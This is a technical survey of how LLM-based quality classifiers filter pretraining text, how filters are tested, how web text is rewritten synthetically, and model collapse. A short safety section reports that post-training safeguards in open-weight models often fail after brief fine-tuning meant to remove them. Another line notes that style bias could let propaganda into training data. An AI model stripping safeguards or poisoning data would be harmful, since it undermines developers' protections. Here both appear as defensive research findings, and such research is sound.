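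They combine the three classifiers by ranking all documents with each one and dividing each ranking into twenty equal buckets, numbered 0 to 19. A document gets the highest of its three bucket numbers, so a bicycle repair guide in buckets 9, 11 and 18 counts as an 18. The combined top bucket would hold 5% of documents if all three classifiers put the same documents in their top buckets, and 15% if their top buckets never overlapped. It held 12.6% of the tokens, which suggests little overlap, although good documents tend to be longer and so contain more tokens. Each classifier alone rated between 9% and 14% of the text as high quality, and together they rated 25%.

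Taking the highest score also lets in every document that even one classifier overrates. Idahl and colleagues checked 10,000 documents from each quality level of Nemotron-CC and still found heavy marketing and thin content in the top level. Ali and colleagues instead keep a document only if all three of their classifiers place it above the cutoff. Requiring agreement makes sense when there is plenty of text and a bad document does more harm than a missing one, while taking the highest score, as Su and colleagues do, makes sense when the builder is running out of text.

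What the classifiers learned from probably matters more than how many there are. Ali and colleagues' three classifiers share a prompt and an embedding model and differ only in the annotator, and their scores correlate above 0.87. DCLM's classifier was trained on a different definition of quality, so it finds documents that an educational classifier misses. Changing the criteria is therefore likely to add more variety than changing the annotator.

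### Which documents to label

FineWeb-Edu's random sample has few good pages. Ali and colleagues found only 11 documents with a score of 5 among about 450,000 of Llama's labels, too few for a classifier to learn what a 5 looks like. That hardly matters with a cutoff of 3, but it matters if the builder wants to repeat the very best pages several times, as the Olmo team does. Ali and colleagues trained one version of their classifiers on far more documents with scores of 4 and 5 than occur naturally, which made the resulting scores less skewed.

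Busa-Fekete and colleagues use no classifier, and instead use the scores to choose where to sample next. They embed all the text, group similar pieces into clusters, and join these into larger clusters to form a tree. Starting at the top of the tree, they have Gemini 2.5 Flash score 100 random pieces from a cluster, then divide the average by 5 to put it between 0 and 1. With the FineWeb-Edu prompt, they keep the whole cluster if the result is at least 0.2 and discard it if the result is at most 0.1. Otherwise, they split the cluster and sample each part. For example, a cluster of casino adverts needs only 100 scores however large it is, while a mixed cluster of health pages may split into medical explanations and supplement shops.

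They also prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the average quality of the data the method keeps is at least the upper cutoff minus √(ln(1.3K/δ)/N), where K is the final number of clusters and N is the number of samples per cluster. With 100 samples per cluster, 1,000 clusters and δ at 5%, the subtracted term is 0.32, which is larger than the cutoff of 0.2, so the theorem guarantees nothing at these settings. In practice, the team relies on a less cautious statistical estimate.

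The method scores just under 10% of the text, but for FineWeb that could still mean almost 600 million calls to the annotator, compared with 460,000 for FineWeb-Edu. Small models trained on the selected text mostly did better than models trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection, but the two filters used different annotators, so the gain may come from Gemini rather than the tree. The method may be most useful for choosing which documents to label when training an ordinary classifier. A builder could cluster the corpus, label a few documents in each cluster, and label more where the scores disagree.

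### Two layers of error

The annotator may score a page differently from a knowledgeable person, and the classifier may fail to reproduce the annotator's score. FineWeb-Edu's 82% measures only how well the classifier copies Llama, because Llama also produced the 50,000 test labels.

Suppose a page wrongly states, in clear textbook prose, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. None of the five criteria covers accuracy, so Llama might well give the page a 4. If the classifier also gives it a 4, that counts as a success in the test, so a classifier with a perfect F1 would reproduce all of Llama's mistakes.

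If the annotator's keep-or-discard decisions differ from people's on 15% of documents, and the classifier's differ from the annotator's on 5%, then the classifier's differ from people's on between 10% and 20%. A classifier that copied the annotator perfectly would still disagree with people on 15%. If nobody has measured the annotator against people, we can't tell from the 5% how often the classifier disagrees with people.

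JQL's human scores show that the unmeasured part can be large. Ali and colleagues chose 100 pages at each Llama 3 score from 0 to 4, plus the 11 pages that scored 5.

| Score | Pages with this score from Llama 3 | Pages with this score from people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 186 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 106 |
| 3 | 100 | 104 |
| 4 | 100 | 13 |
| 5 | 11 | 2 |

Llama scored 211 pages at 3 or above, while people scored only 119 that high. People therefore scored at least 92 of the pages that Llama passed, or 44%, below 3. The share in FineWeb-Edu could be different, because this sample has far more 4s than the web does. The raters were also colleagues from one research group, mostly computer scientists, and teachers might have been more generous. Still, the gap is large, and an F1 score measured against Llama's labels can't show it.

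Part of the gap is a difference in scale. If Llama scores everything a point too high but ranks pages correctly, a stricter cutoff solves the problem. Mistakes in the ranking are harder to fix, and can be random or systematic. Random mistakes, where Llama would have given a different score on another try, partly cancel out when a classifier learns from hundreds of thousands of labels. That may partly explain why JQL's classifiers matched human scores slightly better than the annotators they learned from did, with correlations of 0.716 to 0.745 against 0.680 to 0.699. Ali and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the classifiers' use of decimal scores. Systematic mistakes don't cancel out, so if an annotator always overrates neat formatting, the classifier will learn to overrate it too.

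### Checks before filtering the whole corpus

The most useful check is to read documents near the cutoff, which with FineWeb-Edu's rounding are those with raw scores between about 2.3 and 2.7. One or two people who know the criteria can score 100 documents from each side of the cutoff without seeing the model's scores. If they can't tell the two sides apart, the cutoff isn't sorting these documents by any quality they care about.

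People who build a filter should also read a random sample of what it discards, since a low error rate there can add up to a large loss. FineWeb-Edu's filter discards 92 of every 100 tokens. If 5% of the discarded text is good, the filter loses 4.6 good tokens for every 8 it keeps. If 10 of 200 sampled documents are good, the true rate is probably between 3% and 9%, which is precise enough to decide whether the filter needs work.

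Next, the builder can plot the scores separately for each source, language and topic, and compare the topics before and after filtering. Idahl and colleagues found that the same cleaning pipeline gave quite different mixtures in six languages, especially in commercial bias. A single cutoff may be too strict for one language and too lenient for another. The plot doesn't show whether Finnish pages score low because they are worse or because the annotator reads Finnish badly, so someone who reads Finnish has to check a few dozen of them. Sudden gaps are also worth checking, because an earlier filter may have caused them. For example, the letter-counting rules that commonly run before a model-based filter remove pages full of formulas, and Li and colleagues had to relax them to keep mathematics.

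Finally, a second annotator from a different model family can score a few thousand of the same documents for very little money. The builder should compare rankings, since the two models may use the scale differently, and then read the documents where they disagree most. Agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are right, because both models can make the same mistakes and the comparison won't reveal them. The scores from JQL's three chosen annotators correlated at 0.83 with each other but only at about 0.7 with people's scores. Shared mistakes could explain part of that gap, but the people's own inconsistency also lowers the second figure, and the two figures come from different sets of documents.

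## Testing whether the filter improved the trained model

A classifier can match its annotator's grades perfectly and still pick documents that don't improve the student model. Researchers test for this with an ablation, in which they train one model on filtered text and an otherwise identical model on unfiltered text, then compare the two.

### How to run the comparison

Penedo and colleagues trained more than 70 models this way while building FineWeb, each with 1.71 billion parameters and the same training settings. For most filtering decisions, they trained on 28 billion tokens, roughly the most efficient amount for a model of that size, and they confirmed the main results with 350 billion. They trained two models on each version of the data, with different random samples of the text and different random starting weights, and averaged the scores.

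Small models score no better than chance on many benchmarks, so the team chose eight on which their scores are above chance, rise steadily during training and vary little between runs. These include MMLU, ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation of an everyday scene) and PIQA (physical common sense).

A 28-billion-token run takes about 200 hours on one H100 if it reaches 40% of its rated speed. At $2 an hour, two runs on each of two datasets would cost about $1,600. The same test with 350 billion tokens per run would cost about $20,000.

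Two training runs per dataset is a bare minimum. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) changed only the random seed for sampling their classifier's training data, and the average score of the resulting French model moved by 0.8 points. Their filters improved on unfiltered French text by only 1.1 to 2.6 points.

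FineWeb-Edu's gains in 2024 were well above that level of noise. After 350 billion training tokens, filtering raised MMLU from 33% to 37% and ARC from 46% to 57%. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the margin over chance grew by half. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next-best web dataset on that test, needed 300 billion to reach the same score.

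But the gains depend on the benchmark. Hugging Face found that a cutoff above 3 further improved knowledge and reasoning but significantly lowered scores on HellaSwag and PIQA. Even the cutoff of 3 slightly lowered HellaSwag scores in the long run. In *SmolLM2* (2025), models trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA, another science test, while models trained on DCLM's data did better on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA. A builder who looks only at MMLU will pick the educational filter, so it's worth choosing the benchmarks before seeing any results.

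### The text a strict filter uses up

These ablations don't measure the main drawback of filtering, which is that it leaves less text to train on. FineWeb-Edu has enough text for a 350-billion-token training run, so the test compares equal amounts of good and average text. A longer run may need more good text than the filter keeps.

Su and colleagues object that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters discard about 90% of the data, and that around 80% of the remainder is near-duplicates. They count 0.2 trillion tokens of unique text in FineWeb-Edu and 1 trillion in DCLM. A 15-trillion-token run on FineWeb-Edu alone would repeat the same text about 75 times. They cite earlier work in which the benefit of repetition shrank after about four passes.

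They also trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, with 73% of the tokens coming from the dataset under test. The table compares the two released versions of FineWeb-Edu.

| Benchmark | Cutoff of 3 (0.2 trillion unique tokens) | Cutoff of 2 (1.1 trillion unique tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 30.0 | 25.5 |
| MMLU | 42.9 | 42.4 |
| PIQA | 76.4 | 79.5 |
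| HellaSwag | 70.7 | 75.4 |
| Average of ten benchmarks | 53.2 | 53.2 |

At this length the stricter cutoff has no overall advantage, and it leaves the builder with far less text for anything longer.

Su and colleagues also tested scores without training every model from scratch. For each of their twenty score buckets, they took an 8-billion-parameter model that was 70% of the way through its training and trained it on 50 billion more tokens, with that bucket supplying 34% of the text. They then regrouped the buckets into five levels by average benchmark performance. Buckets 12 to 17 all became "medium", so documents with very different classifier scores could end up at the same level.

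### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked which version of a dataset produces the best model with unlimited compute. They drew 670 million tokens at random from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. Three versions each used one simple rule. The rule for English kept 28% of the tokens, the rule for low repetition kept 45%, and the rule for common English words kept 50%. The fourth version used the full set of rules behind RefinedWeb, an older dataset, and kept 13%. The fifth added DCLM's deduplication and classifier, and kept 2.1%. The researchers then trained models of several sizes on each version, making many passes over the text.

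Their main measure was loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token of a text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, had lower loss when trained on the rule-filtered text, however long it trained. From 330 million parameters up, the unfiltered text eventually gave lower loss than all five filtered versions, and larger models reached that point sooner. DCLM's version had only about 14 million tokens, so the team also tried 100 million tokens of DCLM-filtered text, but the unfiltered text still gave lower loss.

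Their explanation is that a large model has room to learn from junk without letting it interfere with the rest, and junk usually contains something useful. To test this, they added documents with the words in random order. Such text still carries some information, since a shuffled "The capital of France is Paris" keeps "France" close to "Paris". The 15-million-parameter model got worse. With enough training, the 330-million-parameter model did better than on the original pool, except with the largest amount of shuffled text, where training stopped before it caught up.

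They expect false text to cause harm, since a model trained often enough on the claim that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. But they found little such text in Common Crawl. In a brief check of four MMLU subjects, documents that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one.

The larger the pool, the more training it took for unfiltered text to beat the RefinedWeb version. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, about three passes over 2 billion, and about ten over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that the full 240-trillion-token crawl would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. The full crawl is 24,000 times the size of their largest pool, so the estimate could be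 badly off. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the main constraint.

None of the five filters used a language model's score. I expect much of the result to hold for filters that do, because a large model loses the same information however the filter chose what to discard, and FineWeb-Edu's filter discards far more than RefinedWeb's rules do. The unfiltered pool gave lower loss even on a sample of FineWeb-Edu. But a language model given a different prompt from FineWeb-Edu's could look for false statements, which simple rules can't detect and which Mohri and colleagues consider the real danger.

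### How benchmarks can rise without lower loss

Relying on loss matters here because loss and benchmark scores can disagree. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell a small high-quality collection from ordinary web text, much as DCLM did. They kept the top-scoring web text and trained 350-million-parameter models on it. The less they kept, the better the models generally did on ARC-Easy, the easier half of ARC.

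If the filter worked by finding text like the high-quality collection, the models should also have become better at predicting that collection. For most collections, the models' loss on the collection fell at first and then rose as the filter got stricter. For two of them, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the collection worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text.

This happens because an ideal classifier ranks a document x by the ratio p_HQ(x) / p_LQ(x), its probability in the high-quality collection divided by its probability on the web. Suppose recipes make up 10% of the collection and 5% of the web, while physics explanations make up 1% of the collection and 0.05% of the web. Recipes get a ratio of 2 and physics explanations get 20, so a strict cutoff keeps the physics and drops the recipes. A model trained on the filtered data is better prepared for a science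 exam but worse at predicting text from the collection, where recipes are ten times as common as physics explanations.

Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by splitting a collection into ten parts by score. As the filter got stricter, loss on the top tenth kept falling while loss on the bottom tenth rose sharply. The top tenth was the closest to the ARC-Easy questions. The filter therefore does improve benchmark results, but it does so by moving the training text towards what the benchmark tests.

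They also proposed a stricter test of quality: training on better text should help a model predict even the worse text, because better text is easier to learn from. This mostly held when they created bad text by shuffling tokens. The classifier's scores failed the test, since models trained on documents with middling scores predicted the top 5% and the bottom 30% better than models trained on those groups. They advise using filters to remove bad text at scale, not to select a tiny top-scoring share.

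FineWeb-Edu's classifier imitates grades instead of comparing two collections, so the ratio argument doesn't apply to it directly. The warning about benchmarks does.

### Strict filters in other languages

Two sets of experiments from 2026 found that strict filters usually helped even in languages with less text than English. Strict filtering should hurt these languages most, since a model has to start repeating documents much sooner.

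Aynetdinov and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to label the training sample for three German classifiers, then kept only the documents that passed all three, about 5% of the total. They trained their models on these 28 billion tokens for 3.6 passes and the comparison models on 100 billion randomly chosen tokens for one pass. Turki and colleagues trained a single classifier on many languages to distinguish exam questions, chats and encyclopaedic text from ordinary web pages, and trained their models on 103 billion tokens.

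| Language | Model size | Average score, no quality filter | Average score, filtered (share kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 350 million | 34.4 | 39.2 (5%) |
| German | 1 billion | 36.8 | 42.0 (5%) |
| Chinese | 1 billion | 40.2 | 42.4 (10%) |
| Spanish | 1 billion | 36.4 | 38.6 (10%), 39.0 (15%) |
| French | 1 billion | 39.5 | 40.6 (10%), 42.1 (15%) |

The German advantage remained when the training run was doubled to 200 billion tokens, or about seven passes over the filtered text. It also persisted after instruction tuning. Three model judges marked 24% of the larger filtered model's answers as correct, against 18% for its unfiltered counterpart. One judge was the Llama model that had labelled the data, but the other two also gave the filtered model higher grades.

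These results are consistent with those of Mohri and colleagues. The German models trained on unfiltered text saw only about a quarter of the available text, and saw it once. In the English experiments, unfiltered text outperformed filtered text only after at least one full pass, and larger pools required more passes. A builder whose training budget is small compared with the available text can use a strict filter, and should loosen it as the budget grows.

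Strict filtering alone does not guarantee a better model. Aynetdinov and colleagues also trained a model on 4.8 passes through another group's filtered German dataset. Their model scored 33.1, below the random sample, which they attribute to weaker annotators and classifiers. In Arabic, Turki and colleagues got 37.6 when they kept 56% of the text and 37.0 when they kept 10% and repeated it ten times. That difference of 0.6 is small given a seed effect of 0.3.

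The best cutoff may also be lower than FineWeb-Edu's. In *From Data to Device*, Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) trained 2.7-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens of German web text at several cutoffs, using an educational score learned from a Mistral model. A cutoff of 1 made no difference, 2 helped, and 3 gave no further improvement. They chose 2, which keeps more text than 3 for the same benefit.

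### What the filter removes unevenly

An average score on science and common-sense questions can hide losses elsewhere. Penedo and colleagues compared how well their FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu models predicted different kinds of text. The FineWeb-Edu model was better on Wikipedia, academic papers and program code, but worse on tweets in African American English, Reddit posts and general web text. Chatbot users probably write more like people on Reddit than like academic papers, so these weaker predictions could matter a good deal for a product.

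Some of the unevenness comes from style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had Qwen2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The rewriting raised the average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier from 1.19 to 1.49, and it raised the average scores from the two classifiers that Su and colleagues trained by more. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of the documents went from failing the cutoff of 3 to passing it, which is a large share for a filter that keeps only 8% of FineWeb's tokens.

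The rewriting may have made some pages clearer, in which case they deserved a higher score. But the higher scores also mean that a plainly written forum answer can fail the filter when the same facts would pass in an encyclopaedic tone. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz point out that someone could exploit this to get propaganda into training data.

The researchers also scored 20,000 documents in each of 26 subject areas and confirmed that the classifier favours some subjects, such as science. Rewriting raised the average score in all 26. On a sample of 100 documents, people again gave lower scores than the annotator did, by an average of 0.77 points. The annotator here was Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers chose the 100 documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

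A builder can check for this by measuring both models' loss separately on each kind of text the product has to handle, including dialects and informal writing. If the filtered model does worse on one kind, the builder can rank documents of that kind only against each other, as the Olmo team did by topic, so that they aren't ranked against textbooks.

### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

A safety filter removes documents that would teach the model something hazardous, however well written they are. It succeeds if the trained model does worse on that subject and no worse on anything else. A quality filter is no substitute, because one that favours academic writing might well keep more detailed virology than a random sample would.

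In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch with and without documents related to biological threats. A list of technical terms flagged suspicious documents using little compute, and a small classifier trained on Llama 3.3 70B's labels decided which of those to remove. The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about the subject, and the team found no loss in unrelated abilities.

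It matters most that the filter's effect lasts in open-weight models, because anyone can train them further. Safeguards added after pretraining often fail within a few dozen steps of training meant to remove them. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. They could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering gives little protection when the model can search the web.

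Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. This suppressed medical knowledge just as effectively as removing documents, with less damage to other abilities. The method was more effective on larger models, and for the largest it had the same effect as making medicine take about 7,000 times as much compute to learn.

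## Rewriting web text for pretraining

A strict filter can leave too little text for a long training run, and a loose one lets in badly written pages. Rewriting helps with both problems, because a generator can turn one good page into several different documents, or a useful but muddled page into a readable one. Su and colleagues rewrote about two trillion tokens this way for Nemotron-CC.

A generator can also write from just a topic, which is how Hugging Face built Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories. A model that rewrites a page can take its facts from the page, but a generator without a source page has to supply them itself. It therefore has to be large, and its gaps and mistakes end up in the data.

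Training experiments also support rewriting. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of web and synthetic text. Models trained only on rewritten pages predicted ordinary text about as well as models trained on web pages, while models trained only on synthetic textbooks did notably worse. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025) that plain summaries of web pages by an 8-billion-parameter model were almost as useful as Cosmopedia, which a much larger model generated.

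### One passage in three formats

Suppose a local history site has this passage: "The Ansley footbridge opened in 1908. It is 84 metres long and cost £2,100, a third of which the parish paid. A flood closed it in 1953, and it reopened in 1955." A generator could turn it into a table with a question underneath:

| Feature | Detail |
|---|---|
| Opened | 1908 |
| Length | 84 metres |
| Cost | £2,100 |
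| Closed by flood | 1953 |
| Reopened | 1955 |

*For how long was the bridge closed? About two years.*

As a FAQ, the passage might become: *When did the footbridge open? It opened in 1908. Who paid for it? The parish paid a third of the £2,100 cost. Why did it close? A flood closed it in 1953, and it reopened in 1955.*

As a maths problem, it might become: *A footbridge cost £2,100, and the parish paid a third. How much did everyone else pay? The parish paid 2,100 ÷ 3 = £700, so everyone else paid 2,100 − 700 = £1,400.*

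The table leaves out the parish's contribution, and the maths problem leaves out the flood. But the student model is trained on a calculation that the original left to the reader.

### Which rewriting prompts helped

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared these formats, plus a step-by-step tutorial, with eight older prompts. Five came from Nemotron-CC, two (for summaries and continuations) from DatologyAI, and one from REWIRE, a method for making low-quality pages usable that *Recycling the Web* (2025) introduced. REWIRE's prompt presents the page as a draft and has the generator reason about its purpose and plan improvements before rewriting it.

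For each prompt, the team trained a 1.2-billion-parameter student from scratch on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten by Gemma 3 1B and half original web text. Both halves came from FineWeb pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier had scored 4 or 5. Each prompt's result is the student's average over 12 benchmarks, on a scale that is only useful for comparisons within the study.

| Text used | Average score |
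|---|---|
| Maths problem with worked solution | 15.31 |
| Table with one question and answer | 14.83 |
| Varied questions and answers (Nemotron-CC) | 14.58 |
| FAQ | 14.45 |
| Tutorial | 14.30 |
| Continuation of the page (DatologyAI) | 13.73 |
| Guided rewrite (REWIRE) | 13.72 |
| Condensed version (Nemotron-CC) | 13.17 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrase (Nemotron-CC) | 13.14 |
| List of facts (Nemotron-CC) | 13.11 |
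| Summary (DatologyAI) | 13.01 |
| Textbook-style passages (Nemotron-CC) | 11.81 |
| *DCLM web text, nothing rewritten* | 13.77 |
| *High-scoring FineWeb pages, nothing rewritten* | 11.82 |

The five prompts that beat DCLM all turn the page into questions, problems or steps. Prompts that restate the page in better prose don't beat DCLM, but most of them still beat the original FineWeb pages, so a builder who already has those pages would gain something from almost any of them.

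Rewriting also made poor pages useful. When the team replaced half of the high-scoring pages with tutorials made from pages that had scored 0 or 1, the average rose from 11.82 to 12.99. Tutorials made from the high-scoring pages did better, at 14.30. With the FAQ prompt, the quality of the source pages made little difference (14.39 against 14.45).

### How large the generator has to be

The team had Gemma 3 models of five sizes write the maths problems, and trained students of four sizes on the results.

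| Generator | 500M student | 1.2B student | 2.9B student | 6.2B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 10.96 | 13.80 | 13.80 | 14.39 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 12.14 | 15.31 | 15.97 | 16.85 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 11.50 | 15.06 | 14.75 | 16.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 11.49 | 14.68 | 16.40 | 17.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.50 | 14.76 | 15.72 | 16.69 |

Every student scored higher with the 1B generator than with the 27B one. The two larger students scored higher still with the 12B generator, but by only 0.43 and 0.21 points. When Niklaus and colleagues repeated a similar experiment with different random seeds, scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.49, so those two gains could be chance. The 2.9B student's dip to 14.75 with the 4B generator is also hard to explain except as noise. The repeated runs all used the same generated text, so they don't show how much scores would vary if the generator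 wrote the problems again.

The averages don't show that larger generators helped with maths. The 1.2B student's score on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, rose with each increase in generator size, from 10.60 to 14.30. The 1B generator had the best average because its student scored 53.81 on SQuAD v2, which tests answering questions about a passage, against 42.08 for the 27B generator's student. Someone who wants a model that is good at maths might reasonably choose the larger generator.

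A complicated prompt also needs a more capable model. With REWIRE's guided rewrite prompt, the average rose from 13.73 with the 1B generator to 14.58 with the 4B one, then fell slightly with larger models.

Other researchers put the threshold higher. DatologyAI tested Llama generators of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and got average scores of 47.3, 48.8 and 49.2 on its own benchmarks. Kang and colleagues found that an 8B Llama wrote better training text than a 3B one, but that a 70B Llama was no better than the 8B, and was consistently worse for Wikipedia-style rewrites. None of the three studies gives much reason to use a 70B model, but their prompts and generators differ, so a builder should probably test a few sizes between 1B and 8B.

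Using a small model makes rewriting much cheaper. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 1.7B, a small open-weight model from Hugging Face, to build FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens in the four new formats, in about 14,700 H100 hours. They estimate that Llama 3.3 70B took about 352,000 hours to write REWIRE's 400 billion tokens. At $2 an hour, that is roughly $29,000 for FinePhrase and $700,000 for REWIRE. Part of the difference comes from faster generation software, and the REWIRE figure is based on reported costs, but a 70B model also runs about 41 times as many parameters for each token.

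### Why untidy output trained better students

The team chose SmolLM2 because models trained on its text scored highest. They averaged 16.55 over the four new formats, compared with 15.54 for models trained on Falcon 3's text and between 14.49 and 14.87 for Qwen 3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Granite 3.1. Qwen 3 came last, although it followed instructions far better than SmolLM2.

In a sample of 1,000 maths outputs from each model, every Qwen 3 output had a problem and a solution, but only 68% of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. In a sample of 10,000, 78.9% of Qwen 3's equations were correct, compared with 57.3% of SmolLM2's. Almost a quarter of SmolLM2's maths problems contained no digits.

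Niklaus and colleagues attribute the result to "template collapse", in which a generator repeats the same form so often that the student has little to learn from it. Qwen 3's 10,000 outputs had only 40 different ten-character openings, while SmolLM2's had 1,897.

The other models fit this explanation badly. Gemma 3 had 1,857 different openings, almost as many as SmolLM2, yet its students did little better than Qwen 3's. Falcon 3 had only 476 but came second. Across the experiments, uniform formatting had a fairly weak correlation with student performance (−0.29).

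Another explanation, which the team also mentions, is that SmolLM2's developers had explicitly trained it to rewrite text. Its failures to follow the prompt may also have helped. When asked for a maths problem about a page on the architect Paul Revere Williams, SmolLM2 wrote a question about who he was and answered it in a paragraph. That is useless for learning arithmetic but good practice for SQuAD v2, which accounts for more than half of SmolLM2's lead over Qwen 3.

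Wrong answers may still do harm. Students this small score very low on GSM8K whatever they train on, so the benchmarks could easily fail to show the damage from bad arithmetic. It is safer to vary the prompts and check for repeated openings, while still removing broken outputs.

### Better text or better test preparation

Many of the winning formats resemble the benchmarks. SQuAD v2 consists of questions about passages, and so do most FAQs. With SmolLM2 as the generator, the four formats scored an average of 17 points higher than DCLM on SQuAD v2. SQuAD is one of twelve tests, so this accounts for about 1.4 points of the 2.8-point gain in the overall average.

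When only 10% of the tokens were synthetic, the average was already 15.1, compared with 11.8 for the same web text alone. Raising the share to 60% added only another 1.7 points. This is also what one would expect if much of the benefit came from learning what a question and answer look like.

Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and they checked for leaked test questions by looking for runs of ten words shared with the benchmarks. The rewritten text had slightly fewer matches than its source, but this check could miss leaked questions whose wording changed in the rewriting.

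Learning the format of questions is still useful, since people will ask the finished model questions, but the gain from it shouldn't count as evidence that the student has learned more facts. A fairer test would be to train both students briefly on questions and answers after pretraining, and then compare them.

The students trained on rewritten text also did worse than DCLM's on HellaSwag and PIQA, where educational filters tend to lower scores. Much of this gap comes from the web text in the mixture. Students trained only on the high-scoring FineWeb pages scored 7.5 on HellaSwag, compared with 9.3 for DCLM's, and adding rewritten text changed little. Mixing tutorials with DCLM's text instead raised the HellaSwag score to 8.9 without lowering the overall average.

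### How much rewritten text to use

Mixing in web text improved the results for all four new formats, slightly for maths problems (from 15.20 to 15.31) and much more for tutorials (from 12.32 to 14.30). In a separate test with SmolLM2's text, the average score was highest when rewritten text made up 60% to 80% of the tokens, though any share from 50% to 90% scored within half a point of the best.

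Kang and colleagues recommend a much smaller share, about 30%. They measured how well models predicted held-out text, most of it ordinary prose, and a student that sees too many FAQs does worse on that measure. Niklaus and colleagues measured benchmark scores, which improve when the student sees more FAQs. A builder who cares about both could start at about a third and raise the share only if the loss on ordinary text stays acceptable.

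Kang and colleagues report that, in longer training runs, a mixture of one third rewritten and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone with a fifth to a tenth of the training. Their web text was unfiltered, though, so rewriting also served as a quality filter. The speed-up would probably be smaller with FineWeb-Edu, which is already filtered.

It is less clear whether the gains last through much longer training runs. DatologyAI trained 1-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens and found that the advantage of rewriting everything as questions and answers levelled off. The advantage of its own product, BeyondWeb, which uses many formats, kept growing over plain web text. Models with 8 billion parameters trained on 180 billion tokens averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks with BeyondWeb, 61.1% with Nemotron-CC's best synthetic text and 56.6% with plain web text.

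DatologyAI is advertising a product, and it made BeyondWeb from pages selected with its own quality filter, so the comparison tests the filter and the rewriting together. Niklaus and colleagues do not provide an independent check, because the company had not released the dataset and the two DatologyAI prompts they tested were ones the company itself used as simple baselines.

### Model collapse

Models may get worse if each generation is trained on text written by the last. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, using OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then split the articles into 64-token blocks and had the model write the next 64 tokens for each block. They trained the next model on this output, had it generate a new dataset, and so on.

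When the team kept none of the original articles, later models predicted real Wikipedia text less accurately. They produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some strange text that the first model would never have produced. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a passage about translation into more than 100 languages. When the team mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each generation, predictions worsened only slightly.

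Rare material disappears first. Suppose a dialect word appears in one of every million documents, and each generation of models writes a million documents. Even a model that has learned the word's frequency perfectly has a 37% chance of never writing it. The word is then missing from the next model's training data, and later generations can't recover it. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare material early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety left and hardly resembles the original data.

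Model collapse depends on discarding the real data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small models on children's stories. When each generation's model-written stories replaced the previous dataset, the loss on the original stories rose every time. When they added the new stories to all the earlier data instead, the loss stayed level or fell. The larger dataset alone didn't explain this, because models trained on equally large but fully synthetic datasets still got worse, though more slowly.

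They proved a similar result for linear regression. If new data replace old, each generation adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, the newest batch is 1/*i* of the dataset at generation *i*, and the error it adds shrinks as 1/*i*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded.

A bounded error can still be harmful. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can end up worse than one trained only on real data. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Strong Model Collapse* that even 1% synthetic data can stop larger datasets from improving a model. In their regression model, the extra error levels off at roughly *p*² × *D* as the dataset grows, where *p* is the synthetic share and *D* measures how far the synthetic data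 differ from the real data.

The formula implies less harm than the claim suggests. When synthetic data make up 1% of the total, the extra error is a ten-thousandth of what fully synthetic data would cause, and at one third it is a ninth. Dohmatob and colleagues also count any data that differ from the test data as synthetic, so ordinary web pages would qualify for a model that will mostly answer questions.

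Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse when they trained on rewritten pages, and they predict that mixtures containing such pages would eventually give a lower loss than web text alone. Training on their synthetic textbooks did cause some of the damage expected from collapse. They tested only one generation, so their results don't show what would happen after ten.

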